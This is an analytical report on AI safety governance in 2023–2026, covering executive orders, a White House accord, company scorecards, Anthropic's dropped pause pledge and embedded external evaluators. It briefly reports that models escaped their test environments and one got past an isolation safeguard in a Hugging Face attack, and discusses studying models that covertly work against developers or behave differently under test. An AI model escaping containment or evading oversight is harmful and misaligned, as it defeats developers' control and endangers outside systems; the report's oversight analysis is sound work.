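President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. On 2 June 2026 he signed his own order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It revives the safety review but lets developers decline it, so policy has not quite come the full circle that PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes.

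The review applies to what the order calls covered frontier models. Officials had reportedly finalized the scheme by early August. It allows testing up to 30 days before public release, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are taking part. The order also created a cybersecurity clearinghouse and gave federal agencies new instructions on defending their systems.

This is the only one of the five texts that has a government do the testing. That is an advantage because officials may hold sensitive information about weapons or cyberattacks that no company has. But the developers with the worst models have the least reason to submit them, and a company that does submit a model gives the government evidence of the model's flaws without the protection of a safe harbor.

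Microsoft signed both the 2023 and the Seoul commitments, but its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) argues that it is time to require governments to test the most advanced models before release. It proposes that governments build on the standards and practices that industry has developed while keeping authority over the requirements. This supports the idea that voluntary codes can prepare for later laws, and suggests that at least one large developer thinks it is time to move from voluntary testing to legal requirements.

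### The four layers of the Joint Commitment

On 29 September 2026, Trump met technology executives for lunch at the White House, after a summer in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had reached systems outside their test environments. The accord they signed is one page long, with a second page for signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Trump signed as president. Amazon and Microsoft, which both joined the 2023 commitments, did not sign, although Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, also met Trump that day, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Read the deal* (2026).

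The signatories accepted that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). The rest of the accord mainly covers how a company should organize itself to do so. In Mascellino's paraphrase, companies that train and deploy frontier models "should" establish four layers of control. This is worded as a recommendation, but the signatories also committed to the measures whether or not they become law.

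**Internal controls.** Under the accord, a company should monitor its models' capabilities and their alignment, meaning how well they pursue the aims their developers intended. This monitoring should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, both during training and after release. By including training, the accord goes further than the 2023 promise to publish reports, which excluded unreleased models. The extension is important because the incidents of the summer began during testing.

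The accord calls for "robust" controls but sets no standard for robustness, so a company could install controls that fail and still claim to have complied. Deutscher points out that the leading developers already had such safeguards. OpenAI had one that was supposed to isolate its model from the web, but the model behind the Hugging Face attack got past it.

One promise in this layer is that companies will make sure their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Duball quotes the accord's verb as "ensure", and on a literal reading any such intrusion would be a breach. But The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes the companies as saying they would work to ensure this, which is only a promise to try. A company could keep that promise even while its agents were attacking somebody. A signatory accused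 of a breach would presumably prefer the second reading, and the accord does not name anyone to decide between them.

**Internal review.** A separate team inside the company should check that the controls and monitoring work, and that the company fixes any problems the team finds. The team's members are still employees, and executives can overrule them. Duball notes that on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face attack. Under the accord, the board committee should also receive the internal reviewers' reports, which gives staff with such concerns a way to bypass their managers.

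An external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls are working, which is a narrower task than judging whether a model is safe. An auditor could correctly conclude that a company runs every test in its plan without asking whether those are the right tests.

The accord also leaves open who may do this work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't specify what makes an assessor qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would profit from stricter standards, but an example supports the objection. Suppose one developer hires the consultants who designed its controls and asks them only whether staff completed the biology tests. Another hires a firm that does no other business with it, opens its internal records to that firm and lets it report whatever it finds. Both developers can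 say they have kept the commitment, because both brought in an outsider to assess their controls.

Auditors know how to examine a company's governance and records, while technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them. Desai argues that neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess a whole AI system, yet a company can satisfy the accord with either. Standards that combine the two have begun to appear. The startup AIUC released a framework for AI audits in 2025. Its joint offering with the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, now combines a conventional examination of a company's controls with quarterly tests of its AI agents. The signatories could adopt a similar standard, but the accord does not require them to.

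An independent **board committee** should receive reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and make sure the company deals with the problems they find. This could be the most powerful layer because a board, unlike an outside auditor, can stop a release. But directors owe their duties mainly to the company and its shareholders. If they decide that a problem can wait, the accord does not require them to tell anyone.

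The Joint Commitment's design closely resembles the way listed American companies oversee their accounts, with internal controls, internal and external auditors, and an audit committee of the board. Unlike the accounting system, however, it has no legal definition of an independent auditor, no regulator that inspects the audit firms, and no requirement that companies publish the auditor's opinion.

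The lack of publication also sets the accord apart from the promises of 2023 and 2024. Under those promises, a reader could check whether a company had issued a report on its model or a safety framework. Under the accord, the most informative documents go to the board and may stay there. Whether a company has an auditor and a committee is easy to establish, so a flat refusal to appoint either would be a clear breach. But none of the reported terms includes a deadline, so a company that has done nothing can say it is still looking for an auditor.

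The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which could include the missing definitions and dates. But the companies would then be deciding how strictly to bind themselves, and no published term guarantees that outsiders can take part.

### What "morally binding" means

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding", which means that a company ought to keep its word but that the accord gives nobody a legal means of making it do so. By contrast, one side of a contract can ask a court to enforce it, and an agency can punish someone who ignores a regulation. Trump's signature doesn't change the accord's status, since a president can't turn commitments into a regulation by signing them. The executive order he signed on the same day does bind federal agencies, but it concerns vocabulary, requiring them to write "super intelligence" where they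 used to write "artificial intelligence".

That leaves reputation as the main deterrent. A chief executive who signs a promise next to the President probably has more to lose by breaking it than a company that posts a policy on its website. But the public has to find out about the breach first, and under the accord, the evidence goes to the company's own directors.

General law can still apply to what a company says about its compliance. Rugaber and colleagues report that Zuckerberg told reporters the companies' boards would "independently review the reports that come from the auditors". If a signatory said this to customers or investors and had no auditor, it could face a claim for misleading them. Trump did not emphasize this route when asked about misuse of the models. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. Duball notes that he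 left out the Federal Trade Commission, which brings cases over deceptive claims about AI.

The signatories wrote that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads this as preserving the possibility of tougher federal rules. It is a weak concession, because it doesn't commit the signatories to supporting any law. By contrast, the companies that signed in 2023 expected regulation to replace their promises eventually.

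The political setting also made early codification unlikely. Duball calls the accord a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump continues to oppose, and House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technology had made an earlier House AI task force's proposals obsolete. If Congress copied the four layers into a statute unchanged, the law would contain undefined terms such as "robust" and "independent". Legislators would have to write more exact language themselves unless the companies' meetings produced it.

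### The missing overseer

Trump also promised supervision from outside the companies, though news reports differ on the details. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, write that he suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". He also said he would name someone in the coming days to oversee the agreement, after consulting the industry. The Straits Times reports that he was only considering a ten-person board, and that the new official would lead White House policy on AI generally. Deutscher reports that he planned to name an "AI czar" by the end of the week.

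None of these accounts names any member of the committee, the person who would lead the oversight, or an auditor for any of the six companies. On 6 November, more than five weeks after the signing, Desai was still urging the signatories to set minimum qualifications for assessors and require them to disclose conflicts of interest.

Even a full committee would have a difficult job. All four layers of the accord are either inside the companies or under contract to them, so under the accord's reported terms a federal overseer would have no right to see an auditor's report or demand a correction. The overseer could still criticize a company in public, which might matter a great deal for a promise that rests on reputation. But an appointee might not use that power against companies on good terms with the White House. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc.,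 a political committee aligned with Trump, The Straits Times reports. The donation doesn't show that OpenAI would receive lenient treatment, but it is a reason to want an overseer who is independent of the President.

### Supporters and critics

Trump compared the accord to a constitution and called it "a form of protection". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies had accepted responsibility because of the President's leadership. Huang saw no conflict between safety and innovation. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, made a more substantial case for the accord. He told Rugaber and colleagues that it was an attempt to balance regulation with the freedom that innovation needs, and that this freedom also helps companies find better ways to make models safe.

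Some signatories were more cautious than the President. Zuckerberg, whom Trump brought forward to explain the accord to reporters, called it a start and said it wasn't "the only thing we will ever do". Basu reports that Amodei, the most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, also called it a start. Amodei told reporters that the technology carried "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion".

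Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, doubted that the country should put so much trust in self-policing. Jia cited the recent hacking incidents and expected such failures to have worse consequences as models improve. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejected the approach altogether. Pascal argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in how developers compete can reduce the risks, because it is the public that is harmed by the companies' unsafe decisions. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

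The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and both sides could find support in that decision. No American law required the company to get approval for the release, which suggests that a developer will sometimes accept a costly delay without an order. But the decision came after months of bad publicity, with a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack pending or soon to be filed, and the Joint Commitment doesn't create those conditions.

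## Have developers kept their promises?

Developers have kept many of the promises that took little effort to keep and were easy to check, such as describing what a new model can do. They have a worse record on promises that could delay a release or expose a weakness, and several of the largest companies have softened or withdrawn promises to stop development when a model becomes too dangerous. Most of the evidence is what companies chose to publish, so it is often hard to tell whether a company broke a promise or kept it without reporting it.

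### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies that signed the 2023 commitments. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the text, and set criteria for a yes. For example, the three indicators for the commitment on model weights were whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, has a program to detect insider threats, and gives access only to staff who need it.

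That produced 480 company-indicator pairs. For each, the researchers looked only for evidence that the company itself had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so a company's score depended on what it chose to publish. Two researchers scored every pair independently and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. A company and its critics are unlikely to agree more often than two careful readers using written criteria did.

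The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and Apple came last with 13.3%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Apple joined only in July 2024, five months before the cutoff. The other fifteen companies each had more than 15 months, so Wang and colleagues doubt that time explains the gap between the first two groups. They suspect that the first signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

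| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and tracing AI content | 92% | Half the companies got credit automatically because their models make no audio or images |
| Public reporting | 64% | All sixteen reported capabilities; five met the criteria on safety evaluations |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Two showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
| Information sharing | 53% | Two showed that they share non-public information with the government |
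| Red-teaming | 35% | Two covered every risk on the list |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% | None met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 23% | Ten companies scored zero |

The average score for weight security is slightly high. Palantir received full marks because, as far as the researchers know, it doesn't develop frontier models. If Palantir is given zero instead, the average falls to 17%, the figure in the paper's abstract.

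These scores depend on what companies disclose, as one of Anthropic's zeros shows. To earn the point, Anthropic had to show that it restricted access to model weights to employees whose jobs required it. Wang and colleagues gave it no point because its safety framework described tools for managing access but didn't specifically mention access to the weights. Yet they gave Anthropic a point for weight security in general, partly because it was introducing controls that require two people to act together. A company introducing such controls probably doesn't let every employee reach the weights. OpenAI got the access point because it had described an internal service that controls who can reach sensitive resources, including weights. Anthropic may have lost the point, and a third of its score on weight security, because its framework lacked a sentence about access to the weights.

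Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose details of its security. The method can also be too generous. Meta earned the point for child protection by working with two child-safety organizations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Every company earned a point for belonging to a consortium run by a US government body.

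Public reporting is the fairest test of whether companies kept their word, because disclosure is what they promised. All sixteen companies described their models' capabilities, which customers want to know anyway, but only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got the point for reporting safety evaluations. Nvidia had published safety results but didn't get the point because they didn't cover chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. A company could score zero without breaking its promise, since the commitments applied only to especially powerful new models and let companies withhold results that would be dangerous to disclose. Even so, the gap between sixteen and five suggests that commercial interest led to more disclosure than the promise did.

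### Transparency scores and safety grades

Wang and colleagues looked at a single point in time, but the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers have published since 2023, tracks companies over time. It scores them on 100 indicators covering how they build a model, what the model can do and what happens after release.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average out of 100 | Highest score | Who gathered the information? |
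|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The index team |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies; the index team for the other six |

The rise in 2024 owed a lot to the researchers' persistence. They asked companies to submit reports and spent months discussing the reports with employees. Companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025, only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

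Only part of the fall from 58 to 41 reflects a loss of openness. The team changed the indicators in 2025 and made several of them harder to satisfy. It also added four companies with low scores: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. Without them, the average for the remaining nine would have been about 49. But some companies' disclosure did decline. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that in 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

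The index also measures much more than safety. IBM earned its record 95 partly by disclosing facts about data and energy that have little to do with catastrophic risk. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little to gain from a very high one. If so, concern for reputation can lead a company to disclose about as much as its peers, but no more.

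The *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on safety. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published it in July. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades on the US grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F zero.

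Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+ (2.66). OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, each got a C, and Meta got a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

Because experts read the evidence, this index can take account of quality, which a yes-or-no rubric can't. The reviewers could notice, for example, that OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's safety advisory group. But the grades also depend on who does the grading. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the panelists are prominent voices on the dangers of advanced AI. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or a compromise between a B and a D. The 37 indicators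 include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence, but neither is much evidence of whether the company tests its models properly. Mistral objected that the approach penalizes developers who release their model weights and leave customers to add the safety controls they need.

The ranking is still informative because all nine companies faced the same panel and 35 of the indicators carried over from the previous edition. The absolute grades are harder to interpret. The best company's C+ means that seven worried experts found it mediocre, but the grade is weak evidence of how many specific promises the company kept.

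### Late and missing system cards

A system card is easier to judge than a safety culture because anyone can compare its date with the model's release date. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published a short card about three weeks later. In the meantime, a Google product director told TechCrunch that the company considered the release "experimental" and would publish a card when the model became generally available. The director added that Google had already tested the model's safety. But within days of the launch, anyone could use the model for free, and the "experimental" label did not limit what a malicious user could do with it. Google later warned about the model's cyberattack abilities, a finding outsiders would have wanted on the day of release.

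That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments. Google maintained that it was honoring them.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, explaining that it wasn't a frontier model. OpenAI already had more capable models, so it could reasonably argue that the 2023 commitments didn't cover GPT-4.1. Google's argument was weaker, but its promise had no deadline. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a card in late August. It had never signed the 2023 commitments, although it had agreed at Seoul to be open about how it applied its safety framework. The companies could therefore leave the public without test results for weeks, or permanently, and still deny breaking their promises.

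A model card published on time can still come too late if employees have already been using the model for months. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before giving its staff broad access to a model, rather than afterwards.

### The promise to pause

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Anthropic's revision has drawn the most attention because the company had published the first safety framework and explained at length why it changed its mind.

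The original version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, assigned models to safety levels, each with its own required safeguards. Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the commitment covered release as well as development and applied whatever Anthropic's competitors were doing.

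Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without that commitment. It separates the measures Anthropic plans to take "regardless of what others do" from a more ambitious set it recommends for the whole industry. It also introduces a roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic (2026) describes as public goals "rather than being hard commitments". The company will grade its own progress towards them.

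Anthropic gave three main reasons. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The company had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but the federal government had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth.

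The remaining reason was that Anthropic might be unable to meet the higher safety levels alone. It cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its higher levels loosely enough to meet them, but said this would have undermined the policy's intent. The company also mentioned "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

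The new policy adds a requirement that Anthropic publish a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months. In certain circumstances, Anthropic must also give outside experts a largely unredacted copy to review publicly. None of its models required that review when Anthropic announced the policy.

The blogger Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely concluded that it had broken its commitments. Some decided that no developer's safety promises were worth anything, and Zvi asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. The safety index's reviewers complained of shifting standards and recommended that Anthropic reverse the change.

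Whether this was a breach depends on which promise is meant. Anthropic published detailed reasons for the change, as the Seoul commitments require. But a policy with no unilateral commitment to stop is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks exceed the company's own thresholds.

The timing supports the critics' prediction that companies keep promises until they become costly. Anthropic says the stricter safeguards it added in May 2025 came at a reasonable cost. It removed the pause commitment before reaching the levels at which compliance might have been ruinous. Anthropic's defenders can fairly reply that an open revision is better than a secret breach, and that pausing alone might only have given a less careful company the lead. The second point is a good argument for binding every developer at once, but in making it, the defenders also admit that one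 company's promise is not enough.

Since then, developers have talked about pausing together. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive expressed support. The Future of Life Institute points out that every such offer depends on well-funded rivals in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on verifiable terms. None of the companies has defined what would trigger or end a pause.

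The statement is a collective judgment, not a measurement, and it isn't fully independent of the safety index, because Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, signed it. The two don't contradict each other, since a company can be the best of nine and still not be safe. Anthropic had made an unusually explicit promise, which critics could easily quote against it. Other developers may conclude that they would be better off promising less.

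### What the codes changed

The clearest achievement of the voluntary period is the spread of safety frameworks. In September 2023, only Anthropic had one. By December 2025, METR counted twelve, all from among the twenty companies that had signed the Seoul commitments. Ten of the twelve came from the sixteen original signatories. The six original signatories missing from METR's list had promised a framework by February 2025. They were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu, the Chinese company now called Z.ai.

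The Seoul code probably determined when several companies published their frameworks, and for some of them it may have determined whether they published at all. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, around the time of the deadline, and xAI produced a draft. So many companies are unlikely to have finished such a document independently in the same month. OpenAI had published its framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, shortly before the summit, so the code can't have caused either. Anthropic credits its own example for those two, and imitation is plausible because the frameworks were broadly similar.

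A comparison with companies that didn't sign would be more convincing, but there are few to choose from. Of the nine developers in the 2026 safety index, only Alibaba and DeepSeek were not among the original Seoul signatories, and neither has published a framework. Five of the seven that did sign appear on METR's list. But Alibaba and DeepSeek are both Chinese, and Z.ai, the only Chinese signatory among the nine, has no framework either, so Chinese regulation and business customs may explain the pattern as well as the code does.

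The same problem affects the scores for the White House commitments. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other signatories. The Forum publishes technical guidance that may have helped its members comply, but its members are also large developers that had their own reasons to invest in safety. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after making a commitment, what they have done about it and what they would have done anyway. Without that baseline, we can't tell from a high score whether a company changed its behavior or was already doing what it promised.

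Some of the more recent progress is due to law. The Future of Life Institute observes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. But the voluntary frameworks had helped to shape those laws, so the effects of the two are difficult to separate. Anthropic counts this influence on legislation among its policy's successes, along with the filters it built to block dangerous biological and chemical content, some of which other companies have since imitated.

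The documents also vary in how much they constrain the companies that wrote them. The safety index's reviewers found that some of the fuller frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. They found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to the decision to release a model.

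## Who can check what developers publish?

Anyone can look up whether and when a developer published a system card. Checking whether the card is accurate requires access to the company's models, records and staff, and the company decides who gets that access. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting small teams of outsiders work inside their offices, which goes well beyond the earlier practice of giving testers access to a model before its release. But each company chose its own checkers and kept some control over what they may publish.

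### Three claims in one test result

Suppose the hypothetical developer writes in its system card that it tested its new model for cyberattack abilities and that the model stayed below the company's threshold. To accept this, a reader has to believe that the developer ran the test, that it reported the result accurately, and that the result bears on the real danger. Checking each of these claims requires a different kind of access.

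To confirm that the developer ran the test, a checker needs to see dated records and know which checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from one moment in its training) the developer tested. The checkpoint matters because a test of a March copy may reveal little about a model that the company kept training until May. The checker probably also needs to talk to the people who ran the test. A financial auditor could do most of this without knowing much about AI.

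Accuracy is harder to confirm because the checker has to see the results that the developer left out. If a company runs a test ten times and publishes only the lowest score, that score is real but may not be representative. To detect this, the checker must compare the complete record with the published version or rerun the test on the same checkpoint.

Wording can mislead even when the numbers are right. In August 2026, Anthropic publicly reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressed more doubt in a private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and said it had plausibly passed that mark. METR, which read the private version, calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more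 informative. The public statement was defensible, but only people with access to the private version could see how close the estimate was to two.

The hardest of the three to check is whether a result bears on real risk. The checker needs the model itself, time to design new tests, and the text in which the model reasons before it answers. The checker also needs training records, because a company can teach a model to do well on a test without making it safer, and needs to know how staff use the model internally and what would catch it if it misbehaved.

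In May, METR (2026) made this kind of objection to an earlier Anthropic report, which covered the risks of AI automating AI research. The report relied partly on a survey about the use of Anthropic's models. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, because the survey had too small a sample, coarse questions and unhelpful framing, and because earlier METR research had found that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such surveys. METR could make this objection without doubting that Anthropic had run the survey or recorded the answers correctly.

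Even full access may not be enough to check what developers publish. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control. Cotra worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it, since companies rarely make standardized claims that a checker could confirm or refute. Published results are even harder to interpret when models suspect they are being tested.

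### METR inside Anthropic

OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints of its models since it launched GPT-4. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating developers shared their most capable internal models and a wide range of private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR could then disclose only the private information that each company approved.

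On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish everything relevant, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this information and give the public their conclusions. The announcement also cited the promise of outside audits in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

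Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues. The company can't veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

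Anthropic compared this with bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. METR has similar access but not the same authority. A bank can't choose its examiners, and their agency can order it to change what it does, whereas Anthropic selected METR, which can only publish its findings.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August risk report suggest that greater access can leave the evaluator with more evidence it can't share. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under older terms and relied solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it made no redactions. For the work METR published on 5 November, its staff saw extensive non-public data. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to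 METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could speed up its competitors. METR also noted that the company had the right to redact any non-public information, a much wider power than Anthropic had described three weeks earlier.

Readers therefore got METR's verdict without most of the reasons for it, though they could hardly have learned the verdict any other way. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

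### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access" in September 2026. The agreements that OpenAI described on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* are narrower and differ between assessors.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is examining OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behavior. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, that covers a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

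Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team will examine whether training rewards such behavior and whether anyone would notice it. METR will first look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire analyzes the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

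| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools close to those of the company's own risk assessors | Selected models, tests and records within an agreed scope |
| Contact with employees | Anthropic encourages it | Apollo may talk freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Payment | METR takes none | METR and Transluce take none; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs |
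| Redaction | Narrow categories, as announced; any non-public information in the November assessment | Confidential information, but for Apollo, not simply because a finding is unfavorable |
| Right to publish | No veto | Assessors write their own reports; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

Under the most unusual rule, Apollo can't publish what it learned in a conversation with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule guards against rumor, but it also prevents Apollo from publishing an employee's contradiction of the company's account on the employee's word alone.

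Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. The company replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to talk to people who aren't on the approved list. MPR News reported both remarks in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

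Developers have reason to be cautious. In 2026, attackers stole a METR access key for public AI models, and others later probed its systems, though METR (2026) believes that they reached no sensitive information. An evaluator holding several developers' secrets would be an attractive target. This risk justifies strict security for an assessor's computers, so OpenAI's insistence on a secure environment makes sense. But it doesn't explain why an assessor already on the premises can't talk freely to the staff.

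Publication can also come late. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time for the company to fix problems before anyone publishes them. A short delay is standard practice for security flaws, because early publication helps attackers. The same delay does more harm when an assessor finds that a company misreported a test, because the public may rely on the false result in the meantime. Transluce's six weeks run into January 2027, so its report may describe conditions that have already changed. METR's reviews of Anthropic's August report appeared in late October and early November.

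### When a company chooses its own auditor

An auditor can favor a client without anyone paying a bribe. Companies tend to rehire auditors who cause them little trouble, so lenient auditors get more work. Knowing this can also influence how auditors treat borderline results.

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $2 million a year from one developer, and an unfavorable report would end the contract after one year instead of five, losing the auditor $8 million. If a false favorable report has a 5% chance of being discovered, discovery would have to cost the auditor more than $160 million to make honesty more profitable. If someone rechecks enough of the auditor's work to raise that chance to 50%, any loss above $16 million is enough.

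Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The Indian state of Gujarat required industrial plants with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. The plants chose the auditors and paid them. The researchers worked with the regulator to randomly assign about half of 473 plants to a different system for two years.

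Under the new system, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians revisited a random sample of plants soon afterwards and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the technicians' readings.

In the comparison group, where plants still paid their auditors directly, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but repeat measurements put the share at 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The same auditors reported more honestly for plants in the new system than for plants in the comparison group, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

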